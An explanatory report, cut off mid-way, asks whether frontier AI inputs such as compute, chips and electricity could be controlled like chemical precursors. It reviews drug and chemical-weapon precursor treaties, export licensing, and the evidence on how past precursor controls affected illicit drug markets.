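# Which consumable inputs to frontier AI could be regulated like chemical precursors

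## What a precursor is and what frontier AI consumes

Governments limit the production of illegal drugs and chemical weapons partly by controlling the chemicals needed to make them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, needs training data and also has physical inputs: specialised chips, the memory that sits beside them, chipmaking materials, and large amounts of electricity. Could a government control any of these inputs the way it controls a drug chemical, and would that be easier than controlling the designs of the models?

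The question arises because physical goods and information behave differently. Once a developer publishes a model design, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. A chip can be in only one place at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern.

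Drug policy distinguishes two kinds of controlled chemical. In *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) define a precursor as a chemical that becomes part of the drug's final structure, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. They define an essential chemical as a reagent or catalyst that production requires but that does not end up in the product, such as potassium permanganate in cocaine production. Laws often call both "precursors".

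A chemical plant also depends on things that no batch uses up. Its vessels and pumps last for years. Its recipe never wears out, and any number of other plants can follow it. A producer must keep buying chemicals, but needs to buy a vessel only once and may never have to buy the recipe. Frontier AI has inputs of all three kinds, and people who compare "compute" with a precursor do not always say which kind they mean.

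### How developers make a frontier model

Accounts of frontier AI usually list three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Skilled people combine them. Developers first choose the model's architecture, training data and training method. They then train the model on thousands of chips, which process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Further training makes the model more useful. After developers deploy the model, each answer it produces requires more computation, called inference.

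The final training run accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runts took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on models that were never released, experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data and testing ideas. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure money rather than operations performed. Still, a control that covered only final runs would miss most of the compute a developer uses in research and development.

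The natural unit of that consumption is the compute hour, the use of one accelerator (a chip built for AI work) for one hour. Denain and Wu assume a chip that can perform at most about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and expect it to reach 15 to 35% of that peak during the main phase of training. At 30%, one compute hour yields about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or nearly half a billion compute hours at the same rate.

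Nobody can store a compute hour. If a chip sits idle this afternoon, the afternoon's hours are lost, but the chip remains and will go on producing hours for whoever holds it.

| Input | What happens to it in use | Nearest counterpart in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Compute hours | Gone when the hour has passed | A solvent that the plant buys for each batch |
| Electricity | The chips and their cooling consume it | Fuel |
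| Accelerators | Remain in service and run many models | The reaction vessel |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stays inside the accelerator's package | A part of the vessel |
| Chipmaking chemicals and materials | Chip factories use them up; AI developers never touch them | Supplies for the firm that builds the vessel |
| Curated data | Survives training; its owner can copy and reuse it | An ingredient that never runs out |
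| Model designs | Survive and spread | The recipe |

No input to a frontier model both goes into the product and runs out, as ephedrine does. Compute hours and electricity are used up in production but leave no material in the model, so in strict chemical terms they resemble essential chemicals more than precursors. Data, which Sastry and colleagues call the raw material that compute processes, comes closest to ending up in the finished model, but a developer can reuse it without limit.

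### Why compute attracts regulators

Most proposals for controlling an input to AI choose compute, and most of those rely on the argument of Sastry and colleagues, who attribute four properties to compute.

Frontier AI training is detectable because it takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that can cover several football fields. By one estimate, a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Sites have since grown far larger, and the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity. However, an owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show what the computers are working on.

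Compute is, in economists' terms, both excludable and rival. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one user occupies the chip's capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how groups might govern AI collectively, ranks compute as the most clearly rival layer of the AI supply chain and describes it as "easy to meter and to deny". These properties make compute harder to share but easier to regulate.

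Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent.

Finally, few firms make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre accelerators.

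They rate compute high on all four counts. They rate data low on detectability and concentration of supply, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reaches a similar ranking by comparing how specialised each resource is and how much physical space it takes up. High-end chips are fairly specialised and bulky. Algorithms for large-scale AI are also fairly specialised, but they have almost no physical footprint for an inspector to find.

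The case for treating compute as a precursor depends on how much it affects what a model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which describes compute as an input "like fissile materials or chemical precursors", reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that the two have risen together, but it doesn't show how far a developer short of chips could get by other means, and a control has to account for such developers. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) questions the reasoning behind a focus on compute. It argues that the idea that one dominant input could represent frontier progress gained strength because measurement and enforcement required something simple.

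*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), which supports compute controls, concedes that AlphaFold 2, a specialised model, reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with under 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. It also accepts that the compute needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling. But it argues that the most capable models at any given time will still come from a few very large users, as long as more compute keeps producing more ability. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may also slow the algorithmic progress that would make the restriction obsolete, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms.

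### Uranium, centrifuges and chemicals

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium. Miners and processors turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into fuel or, with more enrichment, into weapons material. Chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models of varying ability. Both processes are slow and expensive, can lead to civilian or dangerous products, and have points where an authority can record what passes through. Chips look easier to regulate in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59.

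They acknowledge that the comparison between chips and uranium fails in three ways. Uranium emits radiation that a detector at a port can pick up, and chips do not. Stolen knowledge of bomb design has rarely been enough to build a bomb, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the training. Chips also do the processing, so an accelerator is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

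*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges instead, which is the better match because the chip is still there when the run ends. An authority that controls a material can cut off the next shipment and wait for the buyer to use up its supply, but one that controls centrifuges has to judge the first sale correctly, because the buyer can go on enriching for years afterwards.

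Others have looked to chemicals for a model. A 2022 forum post, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, asked for precedents for a system in which owners would declare the serial number of every regulated chip and report every transfer. It already listed fissile material, firearms and cars. Replies suggested the controlled medicines that British pharmacies must store securely and record, and the ingredients of illegal drugs. Another reply said that the accounting of chemical weapons and their precursors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, "might" meet some of the criteria.

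Later papers support the idea more firmly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes mechanisms that could halt large training runs, calls the convention's focus on precursors "a strong analogy for compute governance". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical controls, repeats this judgement.

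The chemical model fits chips better than the nuclear one in one respect. Precursors, like chips, have large civilian markets, and controlling them relies mostly on declarations, records and inspections rather than radiation detectors. But chemical accounting tracks substances that factories consume, and chips, like centrifuges, are not used up by the work they do. The comparison fits rented compute hours and electricity better than the hardware that most of these proposals concern.

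### Six conditions for a good precursor control

What would an input have to be like for a precursor-style control to work well? Six conditions cover most of it.

1. Production uses the input up. The producer then has to return to the market, and every purchase gives the authorities another chance to refuse it or ask questions.
2. The input is hard to replace. Among the drug controls that Giommoni and colleagues judged ineffective, some covered chemicals that producers were not using, and others failed because suppliers moved to new sources or routes.
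3. Few firms make it. A regulator can watch a handful of factories closely. Controls that concentrated on small-scale operations were the remaining group of failures in the same review.
4. Somebody can estimate lawful need. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances from projected legitimate use, a practice that Al Ramiah and colleagues would like to copy for chips. Without such an estimate, a quota either starves honest users or leaves a surplus for others.
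5. The worrying use needs far more than ordinary use. A large order then stands out, and small buyers can be left alone.
6. Existing stocks are small. If producers hold a stock *S* and use it at a rate *u*, a complete cut-off has no effect on production for a time *S/u*.

The first and last conditions interact. A three-year stockpile of a chemical delays the effect of a control by three years. A stockpile of chips does not shrink with use, so the delay lasts until the chips fail or fall too far behind newer ones to be worth running.

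The four properties that Sastry and colleagues describe cover only part of this list. Concentrated supply is the third condition, and being able to see and count compute helps with the fourth and fifth. A government can police an input that has these properties, but whether policing it would hold back a determined developer depends mostly on the first, second and sixth conditions. A chip can be easy to count and still fail two of those three.

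The fifth condition is also harder to judge than it first appears. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so a rule confined to them would not affect phones and laptops. Separating frontier AI from other AI is much harder. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a large order for accelerators may well come from a company with no plans to build a frontier model.

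### Price rises and quantity caps

A control can work by making an input dearer or by making it unavailable. How much a price rise hurts depends on the input's share of total cost. Suppose that share is *s* and the price rises to *k* times its old level, while the producer goes on buying the same quantity. Spending on everything else stays at 1 − *s* of the old total and spending on the input becomes *sk*, so total cost is multiplied by

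1 − *s* + *sk* = 1 + *s*(*k* − 1).

Compute makes up a large share of AI developers' costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. They put compute's share of costs, *s*, at about 0.70; company filings give about 0.57 for MiniMax and 0.62 for Z.ai. If the price of compute doubled, Anthropic's costs would rise by a factor of 1 + 0.70 × (2 − 1) = 1.70, from $9.7 billion to $16.5 billion, an increase few companies could ignore.

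*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts energy at only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. At a 4% share, doubling the electricity price multiplies the total cost by 1.04, and a tenfold rise multiplies it by 1.36. To double the total cost, the electricity price would have to rise to 26 times its current level, while the price of compute, at a 70% share, would have to rise to 2.4 times. The compute share is of a company's yearly spending and the electricity share is of the cost of developing a model, but the gap is far too wide for that difference to change the conclusion. The calculated cost increases are upper limits, because buyers usually find some way to use less of an input when its price rises.

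So a tax on electricity would have little effect on a frontier developer, but a cap on the quantity could have a large one. If the authorities allowed the cluster of 20,000 accelerators only half of the 25 or so megawatts it needs, about 10,000 of the chips would have to stand idle, or all of them would have to run much more slowly. The developer could not make up for the missing power by spending more on chips or staff. In the simplest case, where each chip needs a fixed amount of power *e* and the power allowance is *P*, the number that can run at full speed is the smaller of *P/e* and the total number of chips. That limit does not depend on electricity's share of the developer's costs.

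The example works because power and chips are close to perfect complements, so one is useless without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary it is to the other inputs. If the developer can switch to chips that do more work per watt, the cap loosens, which is another form of the second condition.

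To hold back a frontier developer, authorities have to limit that developer's own purchases of an input, through a licence or an individual quota that the developer cannot pay to enlarge. A cap on total supply, with free trade in whatever remains, works by raising the price, which a rich developer can easily bear if the input is a small share of its costs. Frontier companies would outbid other users, and on Epoch AI's estimate others hold plenty of compute for them to bid for.

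## How chemical precursor controls work

Governments control the chemicals used to make illegal drugs mainly by checking individual sales. The United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances (1988) sets the basic rules. Suppose a British firm wants to sell pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that traffickers can turn into methamphetamine, to a cold medicine manufacturer abroad.

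### One lawful shipment

The sale falls under the convention because pseudoephedrine is in Table I, the stricter of the treaty's two lists. Table I holds most of the true precursors and a few essential chemicals, while Table II holds mainly solvents and acids. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, reports on both every year. INCB's *Precursors* (2025) counts 51 listed chemicals at the end of 2024.

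Any member government or the INCB can propose adding a chemical. The INCB has to find that traffickers often use the chemical, and that the drug production it is used for is serious enough to need international action. It also considers how widely lawful industry uses the chemical and how easily industry and traffickers could each replace it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 countries, can then list the chemical by a two-thirds majority. The listing takes full effect 180 days after the UN Secretary-General informs governments.

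The UK government's *Circular 003/2026* (2026) sets out the duties that national law places on British firms trading in the most strictly controlled chemicals, including pseudoephedrine. Such a firm must appoint a responsible officer and get a Home Office licence before it can even store the chemical. It needs a further authorisation to export. It must also label and document its consignments, keep records, send the Home Office an annual return and tell the National Crime Agency about any unusual order. For a sale inside Britain, it needs a declaration from the end user of what the chemical is for. Breaking these rules is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

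Much of this goes beyond what the treaty requires. The 1988 convention requires members to monitor international trade in listed chemicals, insist on proper shipping documents and see that firms keep them for at least two years. Licensing is optional. The convention also allows governments to stop firms from accumulating more of a chemical than normal business requires. This would help keep existing stocks small, which is the sixth condition for a good control.

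Before the pseudoephedrine leaves Britain, the British authorities send a pre-export notice to the importing country's authorities. The notice lists the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected point of entry and dispatch date. The convention requires this notice only for Table I chemicals, and only if the importing country has asked for such notices. By November 2024, 122 governments had requested notices, some of them for Table II chemicals as well.

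Officials in the importing country must now judge whether the order is plausible. For pseudoephedrine and three other stimulant precursors, they can compare it with an estimate of the country's yearly lawful need, which the Commission asks each government to supply. If the estimate is 10 tonnes and this year's earlier notices add up to 9.5, a further one-tonne order would exceed it and need an explanation. Governments publish no such estimate for most listed chemicals.

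Governments' estimates of their needs vary in quality. According to the INCB, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate by November 2024, but more than 45 countries and territories had left some estimates unchanged for over ten years. Several had stated needs far above what they imported. An inflated estimate can do more harm than a missing one, because it makes a large order look normal. If a country that uses 10 tonnes a year reports a need for 50, another 40 tonnes could arrive before imports exceeded the estimate.

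The shipment goes ahead unless the officials object, in which case the authorities can suspend or stop it. Exporting governments sent about 34,400 notices in the year to November 2024, and importing governments objected to 8% of them, or roughly 2,750. Most of the objections were administrative, and the authorities later released most of the shipments. The treaty requires the exporting government to send a notice but not to wait for a reply. Some governments do wait, including China, which requires a letter of non-objection before firms can export certain chemicals to certain countries. It added 24 chemicals to that requirement in May 2024.

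China also varies its rules by destination. Under the catalogue it updated in September 2026, exporters need permits to send 18 chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada, and 41 to Myanmar, Laos or Afghanistan, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). The same chemicals can go to other countries without those permits. The North American list began with 13 chemicals in November 2025. China announced each version shortly before or after a meeting between the Chinese and American presidents, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

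### Half a million notices

The INCB has run the notices through an online system, PEN Online, since 2006. The INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) reports 30,000 to 35,000 notices a year and registered users in 170 countries and territories. Exporting governments had sent about 500,000 notices by mid-2025. The receiving authorities had opened 85% of them, leaving about 75,000 unopened.

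In March 2025 authorities used the system to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) estimates that traffickers could have made 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl from it. Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment* converts this to between 700 million and 1.6 billion doses.

The United Nations asked governments for comments on the chemical in August 2023, the Commission voted to list it in March 2024, and the listing took effect on 3 December 2024. If the case had happened four months earlier, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to tell anyone about the shipment. Great Britain did not add the chemical to its licensing rules until 29 June 2026, almost 19 months after the international listing took effect.

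Sending a notice does not guarantee that a shipment will reach its stated buyer. In 2024 the INCB flagged a French notice as suspicious. It covered half a ton each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. After meetings with the countries concerned, the INCB concluded that someone had probably diverted the goods inside the European Union. The fentanyl case, which the INCB presents as a success, kept a large consignment from traffickers, but its effect on drug supply depends on whether they found another source.

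### Weaker rules for equipment

The controls described so far come from Article 12 of the convention, which covers chemicals. Article 13, which covers equipment, is one sentence long. It requires members to take "such measures as they deem appropriate" to prevent trade in equipment for illicit drug production, and to cooperate. It has no tables, compulsory notices or record-keeping period.

The INCB has tried to make more use of equipment controls. It keeps a monitoring list of equipment and is working with the World Customs Organization on separate customs codes for selected items, so that trade statistics can show where they go. Governments reported 130 incidents involving equipment in the year to November 2024, up from 14 the year before, but 109 of those were pill presses and similar machines that US customs officers had intercepted, so the rise mainly reflects increased reporting by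 the United States.

A treaty that closely copied the 1988 convention would regulate AI chips under the weakest article, because they are equipment, and would apply the detailed rules only to inputs that developers use up.

### Chemicals that are not on the list

Traffickers can switch to chemicals that no table covers. In the year to November 2024, governments used another INCB system to report incidents involving 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control. The others included ordinary industrial chemicals and designer precursors, which suppliers make to be easily converted into a controlled chemical and which usually have no lawful use.

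The INCB keeps a watch list of chemicals that are not controlled by treaty but that it has good evidence traffickers use. The list creates no treaty duties, but it helps authorities and companies identify orders that need closer checking. About fifty countries have imposed national controls on at least one chemical not controlled by treaty.

Since October 2022 governments have also been able to send voluntary notices for unlisted chemicals through a sister system, PEN Online Light. By July 2025 they had sent 2,400 of these notices, according to the INCB, compared with at least 30,000 compulsory ones sent through the main system in a single year. But the shipments can be very large, and the just over 700 tracked in 2024 weighed more than 136,000 tons in total. Importing governments objected to about 13% of the notices in the first two years, most often for bulk goods such as caustic soda,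 which many factories use.

A law can also cover a whole chemical family. The European Commission moved towards this in March 2024, when it listed 16 closely related designer precursors together, but it still named each one. China controlled every chemical of a given type derived from three parent acids, including versions that nobody had yet sold. Canada extended its control of one fentanyl precursor to all its derivatives and analogues. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a new EU law and cited China, Canada, the United States, Argentina and Mexico as countries that had introduced such extended controls. The proposal would also ban certain designer precursors and speed up the listing of new chemicals, as eucrim's *Fight against Drugs* reports.

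A rule that covers a whole family of chemicals spares regulators from having to add each new variant. It disrupts lawful trade little if no chemical in the family has lawful uses, but it can catch useful chemicals if it is too broad. It is also harder to apply, because a customs officer or sales clerk has to know whether a given substance belongs to the family. The INCB uses such broad definitions in its watch list, and in 2024 it had to send national authorities a list of the specific chemicals those definitions cover.

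### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, covers unlisted chemicals by defining a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so a government with a hundred times more of a precursor than its industry could use cannot avoid the ban by calling the stock industrial.

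The convention's three schedules determine only which chemicals members must declare and open to inspection, and how members may trade them.

| | What it covers | Limits and declarations | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, and must declare the facilities that make it | Between members only, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with advance notice |
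| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some peaceful uses | Plants must declare above yearly amounts that run from one kilogram to one tonne, depending on the chemical | Between members only |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | Plants must declare above 30 tonnes a year | Sales to non-members require an end-user certificate |

Companies send their declarations to a national authority, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Its inspectors visit plants above a second, higher threshold, which for Schedule 3 is 200 tonnes a year. They check that the plant's activities match the declaration and that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must declare themselves too, because some of them could switch to making weapons. A member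 that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, though no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not then on any of the convention's schedules. It was still a chemical weapon under the convention because of the purpose for which they used it, but nobody had to declare Novichok agents as scheduled chemicals until members added them to Schedule 1 the following year. A ban based on purpose covers new substances, but inspectors still need lists and thresholds to know where to look.

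Under British drug law, it is an offence to make or supply a precursor while knowing or suspecting that someone will use it to produce illegal drugs, but only if the chemical is listed in a schedule to the relevant act. The government therefore had to amend that schedule in 2026 to cover the chemical from the March 2025 case and many others.

### Coordinated export licences

The Australia Group aims to stop buyers who are refused a weapons precursor in one country from getting it in another. Australia first brought the members together in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported supplies. The group has 43 members, including the European Union, and is not based on a treaty. Members agree on common control lists by consensus, and each then requires export licences for the listed items under its own law.

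Listed goods can be exported with a licence. The exporter's application identifies the buyer and the intended use, and the government decides whether the risk of diversion is acceptable. If it refuses, it informs the other members, which undertake to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Members also require licences for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or the government warns, that the buyer wants them for a chemical weapons programme.

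The Australia Group's lists cover precursors, production equipment such as certain reaction vessels and pumps, and related technology and software. This makes the group a closer precedent for chips than the 1988 drug convention. Its weakness is that China and Russia, which both have large chemical industries, are not members.

### What the controls depend on

By November 2024, 191 states and the European Union had joined the drug convention, and only six states had not. But membership achieves little if a government doesn't carry out the controls. Thirteen countries had not given the INCB adequate details of an authority responsible for precursors. Only 81 of the 191 member states filed their yearly report for 2023 on time, and 26 had not filed one for ten years or more. Many importing authorities in Africa were not regularly opening the notices sent to them, so a warning could go unread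 even if the exporter's government followed every rule.

The members also have to agree on what to list. The Commission long adopted its resolutions by consensus, but it voted on two in 2024, and in 2025 members requested votes on all of them (INCB, 2026). The disputes the INCB describes concern cannabis and the treatment of drug users more than precursors, but the two-thirds majority needed to list a chemical is still harder to reach in a divided Commission.

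Officials rely heavily on companies, because a supplier sees an odd order long before a customs officer sees the shipment. Under the 1988 convention, manufacturers, traders and retailers are expected to report suspicious orders. That works only if firms know their products are sensitive, so the INCB has been helping governments identify which of their industries handle such chemicals.

Firms will tolerate only a limited amount of paperwork. The European Commission's proposal would merge two existing regulations, partly to reduce the burden on companies and national authorities (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). When the EU added nine precursors to its controls in 2026, it gave industry four months to adapt, according to the EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026). Governments sometimes loosen controls too. In April 2024 New Zealand allowed pharmacists to sell cold medicines containing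 pseudoephedrine without a prescription, provided they record the buyer's name and address. It left its border restrictions on the chemical unchanged.

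## What drug precursor controls did to illicit production

Some precursor controls have sharply reduced the supply of an illegal drug, usually for a few months to a few years, but most of those studied had no clear effect. The fullest survey of the evidence is the 2025 review by Giommoni and colleagues, who searched 13 databases and found 26 studies that met their standards. The studies covered 35 rules and monitoring schemes, and two cases in which the authorities shut down a company that supplied traffickers. Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of these 37 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

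Controls on wholesale trade worked more often than controls on shops and pharmacies.

| Target of the control | Number studied | Number effective | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| A company that supplied traffickers | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The table probably overstates how well the retail rules worked. At least four of the seven retail successes were US state rules whose measured effect was a fall in the number of illegal laboratories, which can happen without much reduction in the drug supply. When Mississippi began requiring prescriptions for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, laboratory seizures fell by 50 to 77%, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine did not change. Two closures are too few to support a success rate, but both were followed by large changes in several measures at once, which is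 consistent with the idea that controls work best where few firms supply the input.

Many of the controls that failed were badly targeted. In 2005 the US government regulated mixtures containing acetic anhydride, an essential chemical in heroin production. Heroin producers were using the pure chemical, so the rule had no visible effect on the market. Giommoni and colleagues point out that it may have prevented producers from switching to mixtures later. Comparing the market before and after the rule would not reveal this, because preventing a switch leaves the market unchanged.

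The evidence also has large gaps. Of the 26 studies, 23 concern methamphetamine and 20 come from the United States. The newest rule studied dates from 2010, and no study covers fentanyl.

### Heroin and cocaine after the 1989 law

Nearly all the studies use interrupted time series analysis. The researcher takes a monthly measure, such as hospital admissions, and fits a model to the months before a rule took effect, allowing for any trend and seasonal pattern. The estimated effect is the difference between what the model predicts for later months and what happened. This estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same month. Many researchers therefore check whether a measure that the rule should not affect, such as admissions for another drug, stayed level. Even so, Giommoni and colleagues found a high risk that some other event had influenced the results in seven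 of the studies.

The US Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which took effect in 1989, covered chemicals used to make heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine. It required wholesalers to record their sales of listed chemicals and give the authorities 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. Afterwards, the US price of heroin rose by 93%, its purity fell by 40% and seizures fell by 27%. The disruption lasted two to five years. The price of cocaine rose by 36%, seizures fell by 28% and purity fell by only 4%. That market recovered within one to two years.

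These results come from a series of twelve studies led by James Cunningham. In the cocaine study, his team used marijuana as a comparison because its production needs no precursor chemicals. They found no matching change in the marijuana market, which supports their conclusion that the chemical controls caused the disruption.

The speed of the effect is harder to explain. In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni (2024) notes that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian coca field to an American street, and that heroin may take about as long. Drugs already on their way act as a stockpile, so dealers should still have drugs to sell for a year or more after producers lose a chemical. Yet Cunningham's team found that prices and purity changed almost immediately. Dealers who expect a shortage might raise prices early or dilute what they have, but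 it is hard to believe that they would all react so quickly to a problem thousands of kilometres away.

Other events in 1989 could also account for some of the change. Colombian traffickers assassinated the leading presidential candidate that August (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*). The Colombian and US governments responded with a major attack on cocaine production and shipping, and American drug arrests and seizures soon reached record levels. Emergency departments then recorded about a third fewer cases involving heroin and marijuana, and far fewer involving cocaine. Chemical controls cannot explain the fall in marijuana cases. Deaths involving methamphetamine in six cities rose by 9%. The 1989 law may well have reduced supply, but the wider crackdown probably contributed too, and nobody has worked out how much.

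### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The evidence of a real disruption is much stronger for methamphetamine in 1995, because different researchers using different measures found the same thing. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) report that a US government effort against precursor suppliers in mid-1995 tripled the drug's price and cut its purity from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, admissions for drug treatment fell by 35%, and the share of arrestees testing positive for methamphetamine fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change. A slow shift in habits or policing is unlikely to have caused such large, sudden changes in one drug alone.

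The price returned to its pre-shortage level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even at the height of the shortage.

It is less clear which government action caused the 1995 methamphetamine shortage. Dobkin and Nicosia study a move against suppliers, which Giommoni and colleagues describe as the closure of a company that diverted chemicals. In August 1995, a new federal law also tightened the rules on ephedrine products. Cunningham's team credited that law with falls of 48 to 71% in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada. Monthly figures can hardly separate the effects of two events so close together. Giommoni and colleagues count both actions as effective, so their 14 successes may include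 the same shortage twice.

Reuter and Caulkins argue that researchers should measure the whole benefit of a control over time and not only its peak. Suppose admissions fall at once by a fraction *d* and then return steadily to normal over *T* months. The number of admissions avoided equals

*d* × *T* / 2

months' worth of normal admissions. With *d* = 0.5 and *T* = 18, the 1995 disruption avoided about four and a half months' worth. A control that permanently cut admissions by only 10% would avoid as many in 45 months. The same arithmetic applies to any input control meant to buy time. The costs don't necessarily fade along with the benefits, because lawful firms may have to go on keeping records and applying for licences long after traffickers have found another supplier.

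Methamphetamine markets have usually recovered from precursor controls within two years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine markets take longer because their producers have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot relocate as easily as methamphetamine producers.

### Limits on cold medicines

By the early 2000s, many small American laboratories were extracting their precursors from cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines, typically by limiting how much a customer could buy, requiring identification and making shops keep the packets behind the counter. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare the change in each state after its law took effect with the change over the same months in states that had not yet acted. This design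 is more reliable than a single before-and-after study because nationwide events affect both groups and so cancel out.

Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so domestic production fell by less, about 25%. They found no evidence that the purity-adjusted price rose, and no significant change in positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients. Arrests for possession and sale did not change either. The laws still did some good, because these laboratories are hazardous and produce toxic waste, but people who wanted methamphetamine could evidently still get it.

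Most of the replacement supply probably came from Mexico. In a 2023 study reviewed by Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimate that the controls raised American production costs by 114 to 190%. Mexico's share of the market rose from around 60% to between 75 and 85% in areas near the border, and from 40% to between 60 and 75% in the areas farthest away. They estimate that Mexican imports cancelled 62 to 83% of the price rise the controls would otherwise have caused.

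The controls made domestic production much more expensive but barely changed what buyers paid. A regulator who looked only at the laboratories would therefore have overestimated the policy's success.

### Mexico's closure and ban

Mexico, now the main foreign supplier, was tightening its own controls in the same years. In November 2005 it began to limit pseudoephedrine imports to what its lawful industry needed. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 12% in Mexico and 11% in Texas, and the effect lasted about a year. In March 2007 the authorities acted against a pharmaceutical company they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. This time admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. The number of Americans who reported using methamphetamine in the past year fell by 35% and had only partly recovered by 2013.

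In July 2008 Mexico banned pseudoephedrine and ephedrine for almost every purpose. It was the strictest of these measures, but researchers found no change in the American market. Treatment admissions in Mexico fell by 15%, and the data end in 2009.

The ban may have come too late to do much. The market had already lost a major illegal source, and producers were moving to methods that did not need the banned chemicals. Forensic evidence supports this explanation. Different production methods leave different chemical traces in the drug, and Giommoni reports that after the 2005 restrictions, the share of seized samples containing the most potent form of methamphetamine fell by about 40%, while weaker forms became more common.

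Some of the fall in admissions may reflect a weaker drug rather than less frequent use.

The Mexican studies also use different start dates for the controls. Two use November 2005, when the import limits began. A third uses January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to act, and reports a 62% fall in the most potent form from that point. Giommoni could not find a good reason for the difference.

### Substitutes and new suppliers

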